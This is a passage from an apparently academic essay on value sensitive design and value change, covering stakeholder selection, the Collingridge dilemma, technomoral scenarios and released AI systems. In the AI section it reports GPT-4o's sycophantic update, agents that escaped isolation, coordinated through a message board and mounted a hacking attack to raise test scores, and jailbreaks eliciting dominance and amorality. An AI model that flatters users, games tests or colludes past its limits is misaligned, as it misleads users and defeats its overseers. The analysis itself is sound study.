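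He measures the approach against the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, a norm is valid only if all the people it affects could approve of it as participants in a reasoned discussion. A survey falls short of this standard because respondents cannot question each other or propose something new. In the clinic, the patients' objections would rule out keeping recordings for a year. In a discussion, the patients might say that they would accept a week, which could be long enough for doctors to correct the notes.

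Others object to where the values come from. Le Dantec and colleagues, whom Yetim cites, complained in 2009 that designers started from a largely fixed list of values and used fieldwork to refine it. They said designers should start by finding out what matters to the people in a particular place. Yetim replies that the founders never meant their list to be complete and allowed projects to begin with fieldwork, as the plaza study did.

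Alan Borning, who helped develop value sensitive design, and Michael Muller criticized the approach in 2012, arguing that researchers should make both the participants' voices and their own clearer in what they publish. The 2017 survey, which Borning co-wrote, accepts the point about researchers and advises designers to describe their background and perspective. It cites a project in Rwanda whose team reported its members' nationalities, professions and experience, and its independence from the government.

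According to the survey, designers should also justify including some groups and leaving others out, and should separate a project's official values from their own. The designers of UrbanSim, the simulation for city planners, tended to favour environmental protection, but the project was supposed to represent other aims, such as economic development, even-handedly. They scheduled regular reviews to check that it did. This openness lets outsiders criticise the designers' choices but gives them no say in those choices. Designers also cannot explain leaving out a group they never thought of.

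To improve the choice of stakeholders, Yetim recommends boundary critique, a procedure for questioning where a project draws the line between those it involves and those it does not. With a moderator's help, participants do the following:

1. They define the project and its limits.
2. Each participant writes down everyone who might have a part in it.
3. The group discusses who can, will or ought to fill each role. The roles include those who benefit, those who decide, those who supply expertise and "witnesses", who speak for people the project affects but does not involve.
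4. The group decides whom to involve, and at which stage.

Participants answer the questions about roles twice, once for how things should be and once for how they are. In the clinic, they might agree that patients should help decide how long to keep recordings, then notice that only the doctors and the software supplier were invited to the meeting.

This is more systematic than a designer's intuition, but somebody still has to choose the first participants, and they make the final selection. Yetim accepts that nobody can identify everyone a project affects, and that researchers may sometimes have to act as witnesses by drawing on their reading, experience or imagination. He treats Habermas's standard as an ideal that real projects can only approach. The objection that somebody has to decide who counts therefore also applies to his own proposal, and probably to any method that begins before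 the affected people have come forward. It is a good reason to keep the list of stakeholders open, but not to do without one.

Designers may also have less control than the criticism implies. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work in the Production of Software Technologies* (2025) lists unequal social power, business priorities and a lack of organisational support among the barriers to ethical work in software companies, and argues that giving designers more tools does not remove these barriers. A designer who knows that patients object may be unable to act if her manager has promised the clinic a year of recordings. Friedman and colleagues recognise a similar problem among stakeholders, and advise teams to let low-ranking employees contribute with as little risk as possible and to use advocates for people who cannot represent themselves.

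People sometimes gain influence over a system after its release without being invited by its designers. Delft Design for Values (2024) describes Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, share their experiences of the people who hire them. It connected workers who had had little chance to compare notes, and its creators asked them what they thought of the public story about it. These workers were direct stakeholders because they used the marketplace every day, but they still had no say in how they were treated there. Bystanders may find it harder to organise this way because they have no shared account or workplace through which to find each other.

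## How much could designers have foreseen?

David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is still young enough to control, people usually know too little about its harmful social effects to justify controlling it. By the time they can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow". If he is right, late objections from bystanders matter more, because designers usually can't work them out in advance or easily change a released system. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that writers on responsible innovation cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

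The two halves of the dilemma are connected because the steps that reveal a technology's effects also make it expensive to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, deploy it on a larger scale and embed it in social and economic life. A wind turbine disturbs the neighbours' sleep only once it is standing, and by then its owner has paid for the foundations and the grid connection.

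People can sometimes foresee a system's effects before it is built, as the fishermen of Zeeland did when they foresaw what a closed dam would do to the Oosterschelde. Some systems can also be changed long after release. Browser makers, for example, can still change how a browser handles cookies. How much designers can foresee also depends on what they are missing.

### Facts, uses and reactions

Designers may fail to foresee a value problem because they lack a fact, because nobody has thought of the use that causes it, or because nobody has experienced the situation that people turn out to dislike. Van der Weij and colleagues make part of this distinction by separating value change that follows from new information, such as evidence of harm to health, from change that follows from new moral experiences.

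When engineers first chose CFCs for refrigerators, nobody knew what these chemicals did to the ozone layer, so consulting more customers would not have helped. The makers of portable cassette players knew their product well, but they could only have guessed that people would use it to listen to sermons. Google knew that Glass had a camera and that people would wear it around other people, but it still misjudged how those in front of the camera would feel. European distrust of Monsanto's genetically modified crops was a similar surprise, as Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink point out in their chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009).

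Laboratory research can uncover facts, and watching early users may reveal new uses. Designers can also describe a situation and ask people how they would react, but imagined reactions are only partly reliable. In the plaza study, men who only imagined the office screen judged it much as the men in the plaza did, unlike the men who actually used it. A designer who relied on imagined reactions would have learned a good deal about the bystanders but been wrong about the male users.

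Swierstra and Waelbers (2010) offer a grid for exploring in advance how a technology might change people's reasons for acting. Its columns are what is the case, what people can do and what they should do, which correspond roughly to facts, uses and reactions. Its rows are stakeholders, consequences and the good life. A team working on Glass, for instance, might have written "a wearer can film a stranger unnoticed" in the box where the "can do" column meets the "stakeholders" row. An empty box shows the team what it has not yet considered, though the grid does not supply the answers.

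### Why the design does not settle the use

Albrechtslund (2007), in *Ethics and technology design*, argues that value sensitive design pays too little attention to the difference between a technology's context of design and its contexts of use. The approach's founders promise to account for human values in a principled and comprehensive way. He thinks they could keep that promise only if people used a carefully designed technology more or less as its designers intended. He calls the assumption that people will do so the "positivist problem".

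Albrechtslund bases his argument on the philosopher Don Ihde, who holds that a technology has no basic meaning apart from its uses and that the same object can have many stable uses, which he calls multistability. Ihde compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers can see as a cube facing either of two ways, with neither view more correct. Similarly, a camper can use the screwdriver from Friedman and colleagues' example as a tent peg. Albrechtslund concludes that designers can anticipate some uses but not all of them.

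His main example is the plaza screen. He argues that it should raise no more privacy concerns than glass does, as long as it works only as a window. The concerns come from functions that glass lacks, such as storing the picture or enlarging part of it. He suggests that removing those functions would at least reduce the problem. The plaza survey gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, because many people objected to showing the video in other people's homes, which requires neither storage nor zoom.

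The criticism is also somewhat harsh on the founders. Friedman and colleagues accept that users' goals help determine what happens to a technology, and they themselves asked people in the plaza about the screen. Albrechtslund is more persuasive about how others may understand the method. If users and legislators believe that an ethical design process has made a product safe from future moral problems, they may examine it less carefully after release.

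Designers who can't list every use of a product may still be able to foresee a particular one. Nobody could write down everything that people might do with camera glasses, but filming someone who does not want to be filmed would come near the top of most lists.

### Scenarios of moral change

Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink developed a way to anticipate moral reactions by writing technomoral scenarios, stories about how a technology and people's morality might change together. Boenink, in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, argues that other methods for exploring a technology's social effects fail to recognise that morality itself changes. Van der Weij and colleagues describe three steps:

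1. Describe the moral views people hold before the technology arrives.
2. Anticipate the controversies it may cause.
3. Anticipate how those controversies might end, possibly with changed values.

To keep their speculation under control, Swierstra and his co-authors assume that future controversies will resemble past ones. They use Swierstra and Arie Rip's earlier overview of recurring arguments about consequences, rights, fair distribution and the good life. When promoters promise a benefit, for example, sceptics typically reply that the promise is implausible, that side effects will cancel the benefit, that there is a better way to achieve it, or that it is not a benefit at all. A writer can work through these replies before the technology exists.

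The paper's example is a pill that lets people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. For the first step, the paper describes two competing views of obesity in the Netherlands. On one view, people are responsible for their own weight, and obesity shows a weak will. On the other, popular among policymakers and scientists, people's surroundings largely determine how they live, so the state should make those surroundings healthier.

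In the second step, imagined promoters say that the pill will cure obesity and save public money, that nobody may deny others the right to buy it, and that its price will fall until almost everyone can afford it. People who value willpower object that the pill turns an achievement into a purchase. Their own belief in free choice makes this objection awkward, so they argue that depending on a drug is not real autonomy. Supporters of public measures object that poorer people, who suffer most from obesity, cannot afford the pill, and that it will draw attention away from improving everyone's surroundings.

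The third step is the most speculative, and the paper offers two guides to what is plausible. First, general principles such as avoiding harm have survived in many settings and change more slowly than the specific rules people derive from them, so an ending that fits the principles is more likely. Second, a technology makes some norms easier to follow and others harder, which affects how much support they keep.

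In the ending they describe, doctors first prescribe the pill to severely obese patients for whom nothing else has worked. There is no sharp line between these patients and everyone else, and people can buy the pill online, so it becomes a lifestyle drug. People come to see obesity as a disease rather than a sin. Many consider exercise a waste of time, and campaigns for healthier surroundings lose support. The authors call this outcome "the liberation of fun" and stress that other endings are possible.

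Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Batya Friedman introduced value scenarios in 2007 for a related purpose. Ordinary design scenarios tend to show one person successfully using a product. A value scenario also covers the stakeholders, widespread use, the passage of time, effects on the wider social system, and implications for values. For Glass, a value scenario might have described a restaurant five years after launch, where a tenth of the diners wear the device and a waiter has to decide whether to ask them to take it off. Value scenarios help designers notice bystanders and long-term effects, and technomoral scenarios also help them consider whether people will still judge those effects by the same values.

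### What happened with weight-loss drugs

The arrival of effective weight-loss drugs allows an informal check on the obesity scenario. Swierstra and Keulartz's *Obesity in 2020* (2011) presented "the liberation of fun" as one of three futures. In the other two, no pill arrives, and society holds either individuals or companies responsible for obesity.

US regulators approved semaglutide for type 2 diabetes in 2017, as Ozempic, and for weight loss in 2021, as Wegovy. Freeman and Emerick report in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality* that use of such drugs among patients without diabetes rose by 700% in four years. This growth resembles the imagined spread from a small group of patients to a much larger market, although the real drugs began as a treatment for a different disease.

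The scenario also anticipated some of the arguments. *Weighty matters*, a reply to an ethical analysis of these drugs, objects that treating them as the solution to socially produced health problems neglects inequality and the politics of obesity. In the scenario, supporters of public measures make almost the same argument. Critics have also called the drugs a "shortcut", much as the scenario's believers in willpower did.

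The predicted change in values is less evident. In *Even with diet and exercise, Ozempic use reduces perceived effort and praiseworthiness*, Bachmakova, Bahar Buyukbabani and colleagues asked people to judge someone who had lost weight with the drug, with diet and exercise, or with both. People gave less praise for losing weight with Ozempic, even when the person had also dieted and exercised. They were also less inclined to think that the person's underlying values had changed. These findings give little reason to think that self-control has lost its moral importance, though people may still have stopped blaming others for being obese, since the judgements concern praise for losing weight.

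The scenario was wrong in other ways. Its users pay for the pill themselves and so feel that they burden nobody, but in November 2025 the Trump administration announced that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, would cover the drugs. The imagined pill also raised the question of whether it is all right to eat without restraint, but semaglutide works largely by reducing appetite, so many people who take it want to eat less.

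In this case, the scenario writers anticipated the arguments better than the outcome. That is useful to designers, who could prepare for an objection without knowing whether it will prevail. But one case chosen with hindsight is weak evidence for the method, and at least one of the three different futures they described was likely to resemble events. A proper test would cover many technologies, record expectations in advance, and compare scenario writers with people who simply guessed.

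### Is speculation worth the effort?

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to what he called speculative ethics, in which someone supposes that a technology is possible and then treats it as a pressing problem. Someone might argue, for instance, that if brain implants will soon read thoughts, society must decide now who may see the results. People then debate rules for a device that may never exist and have less time for the problems of existing ones.

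Nordmann later also questioned whether responsible innovation requires any knowledge of the future. According to Genus and Stirling, his position implies that people should look for alternative scenarios and technical options instead of trying to know what will happen. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

Swierstra and his co-authors agree that nobody can predict a technology's effects, but reply that acting with a purpose always involves some speculation about the future. They write scenarios to stimulate people's moral imagination and don't claim that the scenarios are true. They see it as an advantage if different writers produce different stories. This answers the charge of false certainty but does less to answer the complaint about wasted attention, since a vivid story about an unlikely device can take up people's attention even if its author never called it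 a prediction.

The objection is stronger early in development than near launch. Brey (2012) notes that applications are still largely speculative during research and development, but that people are already developing or considering many concrete ones by the time a technology reaches the market. A company about to sell camera glasses needs little speculation to foresee that a wearer could film a stranger. Kudina and Verbeek offered their study of Glass as a response to Collingridge because it drew on reactions to a device that existed but had not yet spread widely.

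Even when a scenario is plausible, designers still have to judge whether the moral change it describes would be welcome. Vetter (2021) reports in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies* that Boenink and Kudina acknowledged this weakness in several methods of anticipation, along with a risk of bias towards present values. Swierstra and his co-authors also warn against a bias towards future values. People in the future may have learned something that we have not, but they may also have grown used to a technology and have interests in keeping it. People today can sometimes judge it more freely because they still have alternatives. Swierstra and his co-authors compare this position with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it.

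### Do "emergent values" excuse careless designers?

If values can arise in use, a company could describe every harm it overlooked as an emergent value and deny responsibility. Whether that defense is justified depends on whether the harm was unforeseeable or only unforeseen. An effect is unforeseen if the designers did not expect it, and unforeseeable if nobody in their position could have expected it with reasonable effort. What counts as reasonable depends on the stakes, so the maker of a pacemaker has to look harder than the maker of a kitchen timer.

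Designers can discover widespread objections with little effort, provided that people can tell in advance what will trouble them. Suppose that a device would trouble one person in ten, and that those people would say so after seeing it. A team that shows it to 20 randomly chosen people has an 88% chance of hearing at least one objection (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If it would trouble only one person in 1,000, the chance falls to 2%, and the team would have to show it to about 2,100 people to have an 88% chance again. A team that never asked anyone outside the company therefore can't fairly call widespread objections unforeseeable.

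By this standard, Glass's designers could have foreseen the hostility of bystanders. Warren and Brandeis had complained about secret photography in 1890, and Friedman and her colleagues had published their plaza study in 2006, seven years before the first users received Glass. The engineers who first chose CFCs could not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer. The problems with wind turbines were partly foreseeable. Anyone could have expected the turbines to make some noise, but it took research to establish how the noise affected people's health.

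Glass also shows why the word "emergent" doesn't settle who is to blame. Glass may have led people to understand privacy in ways nobody had put into words before, but Google could still have foreseen that many of them would dislike being filmed. Blame depends on what the designers could have known and done, which we can't determine just from what happened to people's values.

Designers can foresee some effects in general terms but not in detail. Collingridge thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the particular technology. Genus and Stirling add that innovators may be accountable for effects they could not reasonably have foreseen in any detail, if those effects arise from the general direction they chose. For example, a company that designs a service purely to keep people watching may not know which harms will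 follow, but it has chosen an aim that gives little weight to its users' other interests.

Designers can be excused for releasing a system whose harm they could not have foreseen, but not for leaving it unchanged once they know about the harm. As Van de Poel argues about recommender systems, designers acquire a duty to act once a harm keeps recurring. People can also have a duty to repair damage for which nobody blames them. The engineers who first chose CFCs for refrigerators did nothing wrong, but manufacturers who resisted replacing CFCs after learning that they damaged the ozone layer would not have had the same excuse.

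A fair judgement of designers depends on what they could have learned at the time. Blaming them only for effects they foresaw would reward those who looked least for problems, while blaming them for every bad effect would ignore how careful they were. Reconstructing what they could have learned is difficult because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable those events were. A dated record would help if it showed whom the team consulted, which uses and objections it considered, and why it set some of them aside.

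## What have released AI systems shown?

AI systems that keep learning in use are even harder to predict, because they can change after their designers finish testing them. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that such a system may lose values its designers built in. In 2020, van de Poel called this "disembodying" a value. It happens when a system whose design served a value adapts so that it no longer serves that value, even when people use it normally.

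### A tax tool that learns

Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that wants software to pick out declarations to scrutinize. The department chooses a neural network, a program that learns how much weight to give each piece of information, such as the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, past suspicions of fraud, age and address. The tool has to be free from bias, so the designers leave out ethnicity. They may also have to leave out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, and keep the tool from learning from unrepresentative examples or the prejudices of tax officials.

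Even then, the tool may become biased if it learns from the results of the department's checks. It can behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it is an unforeseen result of the learning, and opaque, because people may not be able to detect it by inspecting the network.

Suppose, for illustration, that two districts are the same size and that 5% of the declarations in each are fraudulent. In the first year the tool selects 200 declarations from each district, and by chance officials find 12 frauds in the first and 8 in the second. If the tool divides the next year's 400 checks in proportion to the frauds found, it selects 240 declarations from the first district and 160 from the second. Officials again find about 12 and 8 frauds, which seems to confirm the new split. Honest taxpayers in the first district now face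 50% more checks than those in the second, even though fraud is equally common in both.

This bias is easy to spot because there are only two districts and the rule is simple. In a network that combines dozens of variables, the disadvantaged group may be one that nobody thought to check. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest making the tool optimise for fairness as well as for the number of frauds it finds, releasing it in stages, and monitoring it throughout its life. Optimising for fairness requires the department to choose a measure of it. That choice was already difficult for the benefits agency, even though its tool did not learn.

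### How language models change after release

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, mostly do not learn this way. Their behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, which the company adjusts during training and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. A model responds to what a user has already written in a conversation without its weights changing. A released version of a chatbot is therefore less like the tax tool than its fluent replies might suggest.

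A released AI system's effects can still change, most obviously when the company trains a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in its first year in ChatGPT. Users may see the same model name throughout. Memory features, which carry information from one conversation into later ones, can also make the same weights produce different answers for different people.

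New tools extend what a model can affect. When Anthropic revised its rules for users in 2025, it explained that products such as Claude Code, which writes and runs software, had introduced new risks, including large-scale abuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds that Claude has since taken on longer and more independent work, and introduces controls for when it operates physical equipment. Without such controls, a wrong answer could move a machine instead of only appearing on a screen. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must be able to watch high-risk equipment and stop it at any time, and the limits on its speed or force must not depend on the model's output.

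Models that work together can also influence each other. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents (models that use tools and act without constant supervision) aimed to maximise their score on a test. Each was supposed to be isolated, but the agents built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and coordinated a hacking attack. Such messages can change what a model does without changing its weights. But the incident is weak evidence of disembodied values, because the agents may never have been reliably disposed to stay within their limits.

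Van de Poel thought it might be easier to prevent a system from losing its values if the system could represent them explicitly. Language models can discuss honesty or privacy at length, and companies now write long documents about how their models should behave. In the GPT-4o case, however, OpenAI had written down the relevant value and still trained a model that departed from it, which is a reason for caution.

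### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, which means that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had put the update through its usual checks:

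| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on prepared questions | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
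| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly "off" |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, a published account of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. However, OpenAI had not made avoiding sycophancy a requirement that could block a release.

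The sycophancy could have arisen from how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

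A simplified, invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The total depends on how much the ratings count:

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 7.8 |

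If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the original 20%, the honest answer still wins after either change alone but loses after both, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI chose the good results from users over the testers' unease. In its first public explanation, quoted by Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone praised for a rash decision may well press thumbs-up and regret the decision a month later. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but not whether the advice was good for them.

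The values at stake were honesty and the well-being that honest advice is supposed to serve. The conflict was partly between what a user enjoys hearing and what she has reason to want. It could also involve indirect stakeholders who cannot rate the chatbot's answers, such as the family of a user it encourages to quit her job. Of the three ways a system can pass its tests and still go wrong, this was mainly the first, a poor test, because the company treated users' approval as a sign of usefulness.

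The poor test became more dangerous because, according to OpenAI, people were asking the chatbot for advice on intimate matters more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery could do far more harm when someone describes a plan to stop taking medicine than when they share a birthday poem. The failure was still foreseeable, since the company knew about sycophancy before the release and some of its own testers had noticed that something was wrong.

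After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to letting behavioural problems, including deception and personality, block a release even when the evidence was not fully quantifiable and the user trial looked good. This commitment matters most because the testers' concerns had carried less weight without numbers to support them. Other measures included giving more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes inviting volunteers to try a model early, and announcing even subtle updates. The early trials will still gather feedback only from users who volunteer.

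OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also pointed out that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a personality works well for differences in taste, such as whether a chatbot should make jokes, but less well for sycophancy, because a person who likes compliments still has reason to want the truth about a lump on her neck.

### People who miss a retired model

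A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI faced nearly the opposite complaint when it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. For a service with 500 million users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

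These users valued continuity, meaning a familiar manner and, for some, something like a relationship. A new model could score higher on every ability test and still not replace the old one for them. At least the original plan to switch models overnight therefore failed because of an omitted value. The users' wish to keep the old model conflicted with the company's interest in running fewer models, and possibly with their own well-being, if the attachment was harming them.

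Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied such emotional use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes their four-week trial, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, forming nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

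In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and spend less time with others. The voice versions seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so a company that looked for dependence only in emotional conversations could miss some of it.

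The random assignment supports conclusions about voices and topics, but not about the amount of use, because participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. It did not take a familiar model away from anyone, so it provides little evidence about the distress of people who lost GPT-4o.

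A trial of this size is also badly suited to studying rare attachments. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a random sample of 981 users would include one or two such users on average. OpenAI had admitted in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, and after the October estimate it added the subject to its standard safety tests for new models.

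*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised not to delete a retired model's weights while the company survives, and to interview each model about what it would prefer before withdrawing it. After one such interview, in February 2026, it gave its retired model Claude Opus 3 a blog, as Suleyman recounts with disapproval. Keeping the weights would let the company bring a model back, but it does not by itself let an attached user talk to that model again. Interviewing models about their preferences assumes that those preferences might matter.

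### A rule against cruelty to models

In October 2026, Anthropic extended this concern to how its users behave. Since 12 November, its *Usage Policy* has forbidden people to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes last in a list that otherwise covers harm to people and animals, including harassment, promoting eating disorders and glorifying animal cruelty.

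CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* explains that the rule covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. The rule still permits ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. According to Goa, Anthropic enforces it mainly through a feature introduced in August 2025, which lets Claude end a conversation after refusals and attempts to redirect it have failed. Claude is not supposed to do this if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't tell how many people the rule affects.

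The company does not claim that Claude can suffer. Before introducing the feature, it had observed that Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks, showed apparent signs of distress in abusive conversations, and tended to end them when it could. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. The case for the rule is therefore precautionary. It might prevent something bad, and it burdens users very little, since few people have a good reason to be cruel to a chatbot for hours.

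Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects the premise. His essay appeared three weeks before Anthropic announced the rule, so it is an argument against the company's wider concern for "model welfare" rather than a reply to the rule itself. Suleyman argues as follows:

- Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty are a result of the training and not evidence of an inner life.
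- The training teaches Claude to imitate human traits, which makes it seem to have a self and desires of its own.
- Consciousness very likely depends on biology, because it probably evolved to help living things stay alive.
- Controlling an AI more intelligent than humanity would already be very hard, and may be impossible if the AI believes that it has rights.

The argument from training is convincing when applied to Claude's statements about itself. Goa notes that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, consistently put the probability that it was conscious at 15% to 20%. A model trained to treat the question as open would probably give a similar answer whether or not it was conscious, so the answer is uninformative. To conclude that there is nothing to protect, Suleyman needs the argument from biology, where he acknowledges that the science is not settled. His flat statement that "AIs are not conscious"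 is stronger than that argument supports.

His warning about control mainly concerns what companies teach their models. A company could forbid cruelty to a model without telling the model anything about its moral status, much as a museum can forbid visitors to kick the statues. But Anthropic both forbids cruelty and tells its models about their moral status, so the warning applies to its approach as a whole.

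People can also support the rule without settling whether Claude is conscious. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, told the news agency AFP that these systems reflect, at scale, what people put into them, and that this was reason enough for the change. On this view, the value at stake is decency among people. But if the rule protects only human character, it is odd that it forbids cruelty to a chatbot and lets users write torture scenes, unless acting cruelly differs importantly from imagining cruelty.

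The stakeholders are unusually hard to identify. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash over users' control and over treating software like a person. The conflict is between those users and a company that, if Suleyman is right, restricts them for no one's benefit. If he is wrong, the system is also a party to the conflict. The division into direct and indirect stakeholders has no obvious place for a system that might have interests of its own.

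In this case, the standard changed while the model stayed the same. Someone who spent an evening insulting Claude for no reason broke no such rule on 11 November, but did break one by doing the same thing the next day. So far the change is in one company's policy, which doesn't show whether society has come to regard cruelty to chatbots as wrong. The reaction to the rule suggests that people disagree about this.

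### Observing the values a model expresses

OpenAI discovered the flattery within days because it was monitoring early use and many users complained. A company can also look for such changes systematically. Huang, Durmus, McCain and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, developed a method for doing so in *Values in the Wild*. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations from a single week in February 2025 and used a language model to do most of the reading:

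1. The model removed conversations that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left 308,210, or 44%.
2. It identified the values expressed in Claude's replies. The researchers counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply.
3. It grouped the resulting 3,307 values into a hierarchy with five main categories.
4. It recorded how Claude responded to the values that users expressed.

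The practical category, which includes professionalism and efficiency, accounted for 31.4% of the values expressed. It was followed by the epistemic category, which concerns knowledge and truth (22.2%), and the social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%) categories. Values also varied with the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

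Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In a few small groups of conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, which its developers had tried to train out of it. The researchers think most of these came from jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its training. The study could reveal these tricks even if no test before release had anticipated them.

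The 28.2% figure is hard to interpret on its own because it doesn't distinguish appropriate support from sycophancy. Strong support is appropriate if a user wants to be fair to her sister, but sycophantic if she wants to hear that her sister is always wrong. A comparison over time would be more useful. If strong support rose from 28% to 45% in the week after an update, and users were asking about the same things as before, the company would have good reason to read some of the conversations.

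Using one of Anthropic's own models to interpret Claude's replies may bias the results towards the values that the company hopes to find. The results also cover only one week and mostly one version of Claude. Because the method needs many real conversations, it can't replace testing before release. More fundamentally, it records only the values that a reply appears to express, but a reply can praise honesty and contain a false statement, or recommend caution to someone who then ignores it.

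The method does not capture what happens after a conversation or how the conversation affects people who did not take part. If a man asks how to confront his brother, the study can classify Claude's answer as supportive or protective, but someone would have to ask the brother to learn how the answer affected him.

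## Are the values new, or only newly noticed?

Studies of news articles, surveys and chatbot conversations can show that people value something more than they used to, but not whether they were wrong to value it less before. Van de Poel therefore separates descriptive accounts of value change, which explain why people's values changed, from normative ones, which are about what is valuable. A normative account may concern whether a change was for the better, or the more basic question of whether what is valuable can change at all.

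Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, recalls that when he was young, offering guests a cigarette was good manners. Today it would shock them. Cigarettes did just as much damage then, and people already valued health, so only their knowledge had to change. X-rays showed them the tumours, and researchers used computers to find the statistical link between smoking and cancer.

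Sustainability and the newer understandings of privacy are harder to classify, because people disagree about what a value is.

### Ten values in a changing order

If the psychologist Shalom Schwartz is right that everyone shares the same ten basic values, no value is ever new. He defines values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviour that apply across situations, guide people's choices and are ranked by importance. The ten include security, tradition, hedonism and universalism. He thinks they are universal because people everywhere have bodily needs, have to coordinate with each other, and need their groups to survive.

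Schwartz's theory can explain the rise of sustainability without treating it as a new value. Universalism already includes concern for nature, so people may simply rank universalism higher than they used to. But categories this broad can accommodate almost any value that seems new. The theory is also purely descriptive. Schwartz can measure whether a society ranks power above universalism, but his theory doesn't imply that this ranking is a mistake.

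### Values that do not depend on us

Realists hold that values do not depend on anyone's mind, so they can say that a whole society is wrong even if all its members agree. Their view also fits the way people often treat their values, as objectively true and not as matters of taste. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggests that people would probably give up their values if they came to see them as mere preferences.

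Most realists' views don't allow for changes in value. Many focus mainly on intrinsic values, which things have only because of their intrinsic properties, and regard those properties as fixed. Others think of values as universal properties, rather like Plato's forms. It is hard to explain how anyone finds out about such values, why knowing about them would move a person to act, and why people disagree about them so much.

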